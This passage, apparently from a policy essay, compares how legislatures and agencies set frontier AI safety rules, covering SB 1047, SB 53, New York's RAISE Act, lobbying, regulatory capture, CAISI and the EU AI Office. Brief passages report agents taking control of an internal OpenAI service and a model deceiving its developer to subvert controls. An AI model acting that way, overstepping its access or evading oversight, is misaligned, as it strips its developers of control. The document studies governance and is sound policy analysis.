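An institution that acts before harm occurs still has to decide how much detail to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge or other official settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow's standards are nearly the opposite of the detailed specifications that standards bodies write, so calling them "open standards" helps avoid confusion.

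A precise rule takes more work to write than an open standard, because someone has to do the research first. But once a standard is in force, everyone subject to it has to predict what it will mean, and an official has to decide in each case, so it takes more work to use. Kaplow concluded that the choice between them depends largely on how often the law will apply. Millions of people drive every day, so it makes sense to study road safety once and set a speed limit. If a situation may arise only twice, it usually takes less work to wait and decide those two cases.

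Suppose a precise rule on isolating agents during tests would cost $20 million more to research and write than a duty to isolate them "adequately", but would save $200,000 in legal advice and officials' time for each new model a developer prepared. The rule would recover its extra cost after 100 models, which would take five years if five developers each prepared four models a year. If new methods made the rule obsolete after two years, it would have applied to 40 models and saved $8 million, so the vaguer duty would have been the better choice.

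This comparison covers only the costs of writing and using the law. A precise rule could still be worth $20 million if it prevented an accident caused by developers misunderstanding "adequately". It could also make things worse if its threshold were set in the wrong place, as the computing threshold in California's SB 1047 may have been.

Kaplow's distinction concerns when someone works out the details, not when someone checks the developer. A regulator who reviews a safety case applies an open standard before the model is released, while a jury that decides whether a developer took reasonable care applies one after somebody has been hurt. This difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because a jury would clarify the standard only after the first catastrophe.

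### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues call requirements at the open end of this range "principles". An example is a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. They recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They would make requirements more specific as best practices emerge, but would make some specific immediately, such as the categories of information a developer must report. They also warn against too much detail in voluntary standards, because developers might keep following it after new evidence has shown it to be outdated.

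Much of their argument concerns what developers and regulators know. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A developer that must follow a prescribed method has little reason to invent a better one. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They want close oversight because they assume developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Finally, they assume that companies with millions of customers can cope with some legal uncertainty.

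They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if one or more of these assumptions is wrong. It might be suitable if adequate safety measures already existed and policymakers could describe them, if others such as academics could improve safety measures about as well as developers can, and if legal certainty was a key aim. They did not think these conditions held in 2024. If the conditions did hold, regulators might specify permitted training methods, ban particular capabilities or cap the computing power used to train a model.

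The most doubtful assumption is probably that regulators can judge safety cases they could not write. It is plausible in general, since people can often spot a hole in an argument they could not have written, but Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the things developers and regulators still have to build. If a regulator can't tell a good safety case from a bad one, the developer in effect decides what a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level requires. A crude but precise rule, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on any machine with a route to the internet, might then protect the public better, because an inspector can check a connection without understanding the model.

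Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about incentives does not clearly favour principles either. A developer that puts profit ahead of safety may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may also follow the letter of a precise rule while defeating its purpose.

Historical evidence provides only limited support for moving from principles to rules. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. In-house experts began with concrete rules, which regulators later modified in light of a more principle-based approach. Safety cases likewise spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules had not encouraged companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. AI regulators may have to start with principles because they lack the experts that nuclear regulators had. But the later move to precise rules will not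 happen automatically, because by then developers will have built their procedures around the principles, and each will have a large stake in keeping whatever freedom the principles allow.

### When the best-informed party is the most interested

Reducing information costs can make participation more unequal. The easiest way for an official to learn what a precaution costs is to ask the developers, who also have the most to gain from the answer. Suppose a precaution would cost $50 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, but a developer reports that it would cost $150 million. If the official believes the developer, she will drop the proposal and think she has protected the public from a wasteful rule. If she instead halves every figure developers give her, they can double their estimates, and an honest developer will be at a disadvantage because she will underestimate its costs.

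Excluding developers would not solve the problem, because the regulator would then have to guess the cost, and her rule might be useless or needlessly expensive. Schuett and colleagues call a collaborative relationship between regulators and developers vital, but also warn about capture. They suggest that officials might work inside developers' offices, which would aid collaboration but also increase the risk of capture. An official there would probably learn about an alert like the one of 27 June on the day it happened, but she would also hear the developer's view of the risk every day and might never meet anyone who would bear the harm.

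Principles make this problem worse in one respect. A legislature adopts a precise rule in a public vote, and a nonprofit can at least find out when the vote will happen. If the statute contains only a principle, officials and developers settle much of its practical meaning in a long series of technical reviews. A developer already employs people who can attend these reviews, but a household that would have had to spend $100 to take part in a single decision would have to spend far more to follow every review.

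Officials can use developers' knowledge without taking their word for it. They can compare one developer's claimed costs with the practice of another that already takes the precaution, penalise false statements, or run their own tests on the most important points. Liability removes the need to ask developers about costs, because a developer that expects to pay for a harm has reason to estimate the cost of preventing it accurately. This fails when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for.

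Publishing what officials learn would help people outside the industry take part, because a nonprofit or a journalist could then examine a safety case without having to obtain one. For the most dangerous capabilities, officials may have good reason to keep a full account of a model's safeguards secret, since it would help criminals get around the safeguards as well as help critics find weaknesses in them. The developer that wrote the account would then be the only interested party able to argue with officials about it.

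## Legislatures: how safety statutes are made

Legislators do more of their work in public than officials who review a confidential safety case. In California, anyone can read a bill, each set of amendments, the staff's analysis and most of the votes. We therefore have a fairly good record of who took part in the state's two attempts at a frontier AI statute, SB 1047 and SB 53, and what they got. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

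### Drafting and committee

Legislators with small staffs rarely draft technical bills alone. In California, outside groups known as sponsors often propose a bill, help write it and campaign for it. The co-sponsors of SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, both quoted in Wiener's statement on the veto, published by the California State Senate. The California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action as a sponsor of the later bill too, with two other advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. These groups resemble the highly committed members who, in Komesar's account, act for a passive majority. They can pay people to work on AI policy full-time. But they are unelected, and a household that had never heard of the bills had no say in what they asked for.

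Taking part is much easier once a bill reaches committee, because an organisation can send a letter and staff will list it as a supporter or an opponent. By 9 September 2025, 48 organisations had registered support for SB 53 and eight had registered opposition. The supporters included unions, the California Democratic Party, the University of California, children's advocates and many AI safety nonprofits. The opponents were all business associations. An association lets companies split the cost of lobbying and keeps their own names off the list.

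Committees can make a bill stricter. When California's SB 1047 reached an Assembly committee in 2024, Assembly staff proposed amendments that would remove an exemption, require outside audits from 2028 and let a new state body update the definition of a covered model. The version that reached the governor moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

### Late amendments

In August 2024, two weeks before the final votes on SB 1047, Wiener amended the bill to make many of the changes that developers wanted. Calvin, on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes and the complaints behind several of them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Some stakeholders feared premature enforcement, so Wiener limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Others feared too much bureaucracy, so he dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier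 Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also removed a rule on uniform pricing after startups and larger companies objected. To protect people who build on freely available models, he exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune (further train) an existing model.

Calvin mostly writes of "stakeholders", which makes it hard to tell which company asked for what, but Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic helped influence the revisions. On 21 August the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Wiener, as quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), said he had addressed industry leaders'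 core concerns, though not every stakeholder got everything it wanted.

The August amendments also included provisions that developers had less reason to want. They would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, and penalized auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

SB 53 changed even later. Wiener amended it on 5 September 2025, and the Assembly passed it on 12 September. Anyone who wanted to respond in that week had to find the amendments, understand 13 changes and reach a legislator. Lobbyists do this for a living, but for the supporters with no staff in Sacramento, the state capital, it was probably much harder than sending the original letter.

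### The governor's signature

The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes on SB 1047 as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 Assembly votes were fewer than the 54 of 80 needed. A group that has lost in both houses can still win by persuading the governor to veto the bill, which makes the last stage attractive to anyone with good access to the governor's office.

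Newsom objected to the bill's computing and cost thresholds. He warned in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

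These reasons do not fit well with SB 53, which he signed a year later. It kept the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focused on large companies even more than SB 1047 had. Perhaps he minded a crude threshold less when the duties attached to it were light. Industry opposition, which the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) mentions, may also have mattered, but a governor's veto message is poor evidence of who persuaded him.

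### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Newsom, with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as he signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
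|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; the attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Testing | Test before release, keep records that let others repeat the tests, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments; no ban on release |
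| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down promptly | No requirement |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | Large developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

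SB 53 leaves the content of the safety rules mostly to developers. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it chooses the methods and thresholds, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The statute does stop a developer from quietly ignoring its own policy, which is partly why Anthropic supported the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly staff analysis, quotes a letter in which Anthropic said that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without them competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. That argument is not wrong just because Anthropic stood to gain from the law, which would make its rivals pay for practices it had already paid for.

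Penalties are much smaller under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million in computing, the bill's minimum, could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion model, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a large developer, as SB 53 defines one. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can seek the fine before anyone gets hurt, when a developer fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework.

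SB 1047 would have required developers to report a wider range of incidents than SB 53 does, and to report them sooner. On 5 July 2026, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, or a serious failure of controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. If the takeover met that test, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general by 8 July. Under SB 53 the deadline would have been 20 July, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the takeover. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour.

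The September amendments to SB 53 narrowed its reporting duty by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

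The Assembly analysis does not record who asked for each change, but it quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups thanked Wiener for recent improvements and asked for 60 days to correct violations before enforcement, more flexible deadlines for incident reports and stronger protection for trade secrets. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also opposed the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had made the same point, but Wiener kept the threshold.

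Shaffer's method is to count who speaks and then check whose wording survives. For SB 53, supporters outnumbered opponents by 48 to eight, yet most of the September changes moved the bill towards the opponents' position. Minoritarian bias could explain this, but a careful senator who had lost one bill to a veto might have made the same changes without any lobbying. The final text still went too far for some legislators. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, before the Assembly added the duties to publish safety frameworks, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29–8.

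### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass changes to it, called a chapter amendment. Much of the bargaining then happens between the governor's office and a few legislators after the public vote, when outsiders may not know that the terms are still being negotiated.

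The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*. According to the paper, New York's original bill required outside evaluations, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. The protections for whistleblowers were also removed. Legislators dropped a provision on distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and can be cheap and powerful. They also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million.

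Other parts of the act stayed strict or became stricter. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The final version also added loss of control to the risks it covers and lowered the death threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Illinois has since kept outside audits mandatory in its own frontier AI bill. So industry opposition did not decide every provision, and its effect on the same provision varied by state.

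CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to industry practice became law. It attributes this only partly to lobbying. The same few companies, researchers and nonprofits also advised several governments at once, and their ideas converged. Some of the nonprofits shared philanthropic funders. Each side of these negotiations therefore consisted of a fairly small group, and CSIS noted that people from poorer countries were almost entirely absent.

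### What the money shows

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. AI developers and their investors have committed far more to elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group on the other side of the debate, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

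Scherer (2016) assumed that richer participants have more influence in legislatures, agencies and courts alike. That is plausible, but spending totals do not prove it. Donors often give to candidates who already agree with them. A company may spend most when it expects to lose, in which case high spending would be associated with defeat. And some lobbying works because the lobbyist is right about a badly drafted clause.

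Better evidence would come from comparing what a group asked for with the final text. Anthropic's role in the August 2024 amendments is the closest example, but nobody outside Wiener's office knows what he would have done without the company's letter. The election results also count against a simple link between money and success. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, and voters across the country rejected something the industry badly wanted.

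### The vote on data centres

Developers train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related facilities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ohio's voters banned data centre construction outright. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both houses of Congress.

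Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar result from NBC as an apparent mandate to address AI policy.

That reading is too generous, because when pollsters ask about one issue at a time, voters can call every issue important. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. President Trump's 38% approval rating probably helped the Democrats more than data centres did. Survey researchers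 writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics, but this does not show that data centres changed their votes.

Still, a normally passive majority did take part, and the participation condition helps to explain why. People who live near a data centre can hear it and may blame it for a higher electricity bill, so they learn about their stake without looking for information. A ballot measure then lets them act by making one more mark on a ballot paper they already have. Catastrophic risk from a frontier model has no local site and does not raise anyone's bills, so people do not learn about their stake in the same way. The California and New York statutes also never went to a public vote.

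People's reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local. The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Some of that 13% may have been thinking of catastrophes, but others may have meant jobs or fake videos.

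The 2026 exit polls are weak evidence of public demand for frontier safety rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby. Someone who already dislikes AI may well support a safety statute if a legislator proposes one, but a question about "AI and data centres" cannot distinguish people worried about engineered pathogens from people worried about well water.

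The vote could still affect those rules. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development, and his voters could not choose one position without the other. Legislators who want federal safety rules are also more likely to be heard now that their colleagues think AI is an issue that wins elections.

A majority roused by anger about electricity bills may produce a frontier AI law that addresses the bills but misses the danger that safety researchers worry about. A ban on data-centre construction in Ohio, for example, does not make any model safer if developers can train it in another state. The ban may also deprive towns of tax revenue. More Americans expected data centres to raise that revenue than to lower it.

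### Authority, expertise and delegation

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the legal scholar Scherer (2016) compared legislatures, agencies and courts as makers of AI rules. He thought legislatures should set the goals of regulation because their members answer to voters and are more open to direct contact with the public. How much risk a society should accept is partly a question of values. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will kill a thousand people in a year, but has no special authority to decide whether one in ten million is low enough.

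Scherer acknowledged that voters have limited control over legislation, because they choose a candidate on her views as a whole and rarely know what a particular bill contains. Legislators also spend much of their time raising money. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on calls to donors and other contacts. Voters can email their legislators, but people who can finance a campaign are likely to get longer conversations with them.

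The main weakness he saw was a lack of expertise. Legislators learn about technology from lobbyists and from committee hearings, and only the committee's members hear the witnesses. Newsom's expert group partly addressed this, because its report gave legislators a source other than the developers' letters. But the report took about nine months, and legislators could not easily commission one for every new kind of model.

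Slow revision is probably harder to fix. CSIS reported that the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and concluded that SB 53's threshold would in practice cover only two developers, OpenAI and xAI. This is very likely an undercount, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a developer used, and Anthropic assumed in its letter that the law would apply to it. But if a threshold turns out to be wrong, California's legislature has to pass another bill to change it, and that bill would have to go through all the stages at which SB 1047 was set back.

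Legislators can also move too fast. After a deadly accident they might pass a severe law within weeks, and it would then be as hard to revise as any other. Two chambers and a veto offer some protection against this, but they can also block good laws, as supporters of SB 1047 would say. An expiry date might work better, since legislators would have to reconsider the law once the alarm had passed.

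Scherer proposed that legislators set the purpose of the rules and delegate their content to an agency. Legislators would keep control through the agency's budget, hearings and their power to take the job back. He wrote about national legislatures because he expected AI research to move too easily for a state to govern much of it. California has more reach than he allowed for, since several leading developers have their headquarters there, although a federal law could displace its laws.

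His answer depends on legislators being willing to delegate, and in California they became less willing with each draft. The first version of SB 1047 would have created a new state body to oversee frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The final version would have let an existing agency update the computing threshold every year, subject to approval by a nine-member board with one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. Under the law as signed, the Department of Technology sends legislators a nonbinding recommendation every year.

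## Agencies: delegated power and who is heard

The usual remedy for slow revision of laws is to let an agency write the detailed rules, as Congress has done for medicines, air pollution and banking. California's legislators turned this down for SB 53 and kept the power to revise it themselves. An agency can also employ engineers for years, but its work attracts far less attention than a vote on a famous bill.

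### How an agency makes a rule

Suppose Congress required a federal agency by statute to make sure that developers adequately isolate their AI agents during tests. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency would normally use a process called notice and comment.

To draft a rule, officials read research, ask developers for data and meet people who want to influence them. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the most important drafts. The agency then publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites written comments from anyone, often for 30 or 60 days. Officials must consider the comments and answer the significant points when they publish the final rule. Someone the rule harms can then sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency went beyond the statute, skipped a step or reasoned badly.

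In Komesar's condition, p × s > c, a household's effect on the outcome, p, is lower at an agency than in a legislature, even though anyone can comment for free. Legislators need votes, which a household can offer without technical knowledge. Agency officials aren't elected, and they mostly need information from outsiders. A developer can tell them what a second barrier between an AI agent and the internet would cost, but a household that writes to say it is worried adds nothing they don't already know.

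### What the studies of participation found

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, unlike other commenters, had an important influence on the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

Agencies do much of the work on a rule before the public comment period opens. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside groups per rule. About 170 of these were with industry, of which roughly half were informal letters, calls and meetings and the rest came from the EPA's own requests for information. State regulators averaged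 nine contacts per rule and public interest groups 0.7. They report that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, although their own averages of 84 and 0.7 give a ratio of 120.

The EPA had good reasons for these contacts. One official said that without industry's help, staff would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Companies also saw the value of contacting the agency early. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started.

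Industry sent 81% of the comments on the EPA's proposals. It averaged 35 comments per rule, compared with 2.4 from public interest groups, which did not comment on more than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the EPA then made, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The findings about how the rules changed are less certain than the counts of contacts. The researchers who classified the changes often disagreed and could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting industry to push back, in which case a weakened final rule might be close to what officials had planned.

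Public interest groups had a lot of influence over whether and when the EPA issued rules, but little over what the rules required. The agency issued 73% of the rules under court orders enforcing statutory deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that such groups brought most or all of the lawsuits. These suits are cheap because the court only has to decide whether Congress set a deadline and whether the EPA missed it.

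Court review did little to correct the imbalance. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that courts reviewed only 8% of the same 90 rules. The possibility of review may even help industry. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that officials have to answer detailed comments to satisfy a judge, and regulated firms write nearly all of those comments.

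Air pollution standards are obscure, but participation can be unbalanced on famous rules too. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied the Volcker rule, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrict banks' risky trading on their own account. Regulators asked for comments before proposing the details and received about 8,000 letters, 91% of which were nearly identical copies of a form letter organised by three public interest groups. Private citizens wrote another 515 letters of their own, which averaged 86 words. Many of these writers were furious with the banks, but their letters gave regulators almost no guidance on the rule's ambiguous terms. The longest letter, from a financial industry association, was 19,500 words.

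Five agencies also published logs of their meetings. Banks and other financial institutions, their law firms and their trade groups had 418 meetings, or 93%, and JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. Everyone else, including the senators who had sponsored the rule, had 31. Public anger led to thousands of letters but very few meetings. Law firms usually brought their clients, so Krawiec may have counted some meetings more than once. The logs also show only who tried to influence the rule, not who succeeded.

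Krawiec also found that competition within the industry did not make up for the missing voices. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have argued for strict limits on those desks, but they mostly wanted regulators to protect their own business with the banks. Rivalry between AI developers could also fail to make up for missing voices, although Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that developers sometimes disagree about a safety rule.

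### AI consultations and the problem of capture

The evidence on AI is more mixed. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group but only 27% of the total. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm officials with information.

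That finding is encouraging, but a developer's most useful information is often about its own models and isn't in any publication it could cite. Many of the consultations also sought information for guidance or a report, so developers probably had less at stake than they would with a binding rule. The study could not cover private meetings, where the air pollution and Volcker studies found the largest imbalances. Tran and colleagues also left out more than 10,000 short comments, mostly from individuals, because earlier research suggested these rarely contain much substance.

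Capture is a regulator's lasting tendency to serve the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribes, since an official may come to share developers' view of the risks or hope to work for one of them later. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

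For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials work on), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned industry's management of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The counts show how many of these experts raised each kind of influence, not how often it occurs.

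A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because the company may have been right about it. Officials can also consider comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

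### CAISI and the EU AI Office

The United States has no agency with general power to make safety rules for frontier AI. The closest thing is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. It has examined unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, but developers cooperate voluntarily. The European Union gave much stronger powers to the AI Office within the European Commission, its executive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026.

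| | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer | Can demand documents and access to a model |
| Power over a risky model | None | Can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Staff | Under a third of the number at the British AI Security Institute | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
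| Budget | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million under the AI Act, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can amend the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act.

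These powers were three months old in November 2026, too new for anyone to know how firmly the AI Office will use them. Its 125 staff also do much besides enforcement, including promoting AI in Europe. Even if they all supervised models, the team would be small, since a single developer can employ more people than that on safety.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, although models had improved a great deal. The president's science adviser told Congress that the center struggles to recruit experts who could earn more in industry. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026, which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. The bill's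 sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million.

Its independence is also weak. In April, the White House removed a new director after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

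CAISI had little influence when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. It seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders whom the president listened to. Notice and comment favors people who can afford to take part, but everyone else at least learns that a decision is coming. Households, nonprofits and even small developers had no comparable opportunity to influence the export-control decision.

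### What American courts let an agency do

Congress could give CAISI or a new agency powers like the AI Office's, but the wording of the statute would matter more than it used to. From 1984, under the *Chevron* precedent, courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

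Suppose a statute banned the release of any "unsafe" model, and an agency interpreted "unsafe" to include any model without an outside audit. Under *Chevron*, a court might have accepted this as one reasonable reading. Now the court has to find the best reading itself, and it may decide that a model can be safe without an audit. A judge can still consider the agency's expertise, but doesn't have to accept its interpretation.

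Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, either by expressly letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. Congress would therefore do better to ban the release of a model without "such safeguards as the agency determines are appropriate" than to ban "unsafe" models and hope courts share the agency's view.

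The major questions doctrine restricts agencies further. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. It found no clear authorisation for an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Officials who tried to license frontier models under an old consumer protection law would very probably lose in court. To survive both doctrines, a statute would have to say plainly that the agency may stop a release, describe which models are covered, let the agency update that description, and list what officials must consider.

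These doctrines make the principles that Schuett and colleagues favor riskier for a federal agency. A judge might read a duty to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" as a grant of discretion to the agency, or might decide to define "acceptable" herself. That uncertainty gives a developer facing an expensive requirement good reason to sue. But a nonprofit with the right to sue could also challenge a captured agency's weak interpretation of a strict statute, and the agency could no longer rely on *Chevron* to defend it.

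### Approval before release

The most demanding power Congress could grant an agency is approval regulation, under which nobody may sell a product until the agency agrees that the evidence supports it. American drug regulation is the usual model. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. It then runs trials in stages and submits the results, and it cannot market the drug if the FDA finds them inadequate.

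Requiring approval for frontier AI lets an agency act before a catastrophe whose damages the developer could not pay. It also gives developers a reason to run tests, which a disclosure duty alone does not. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system in detail but recommends laying much of the groundwork before applying it to frontier models. It also points out that the FDA had already authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most of those devices, however, do one defined job that an agency can test, such as finding tumours in scans.

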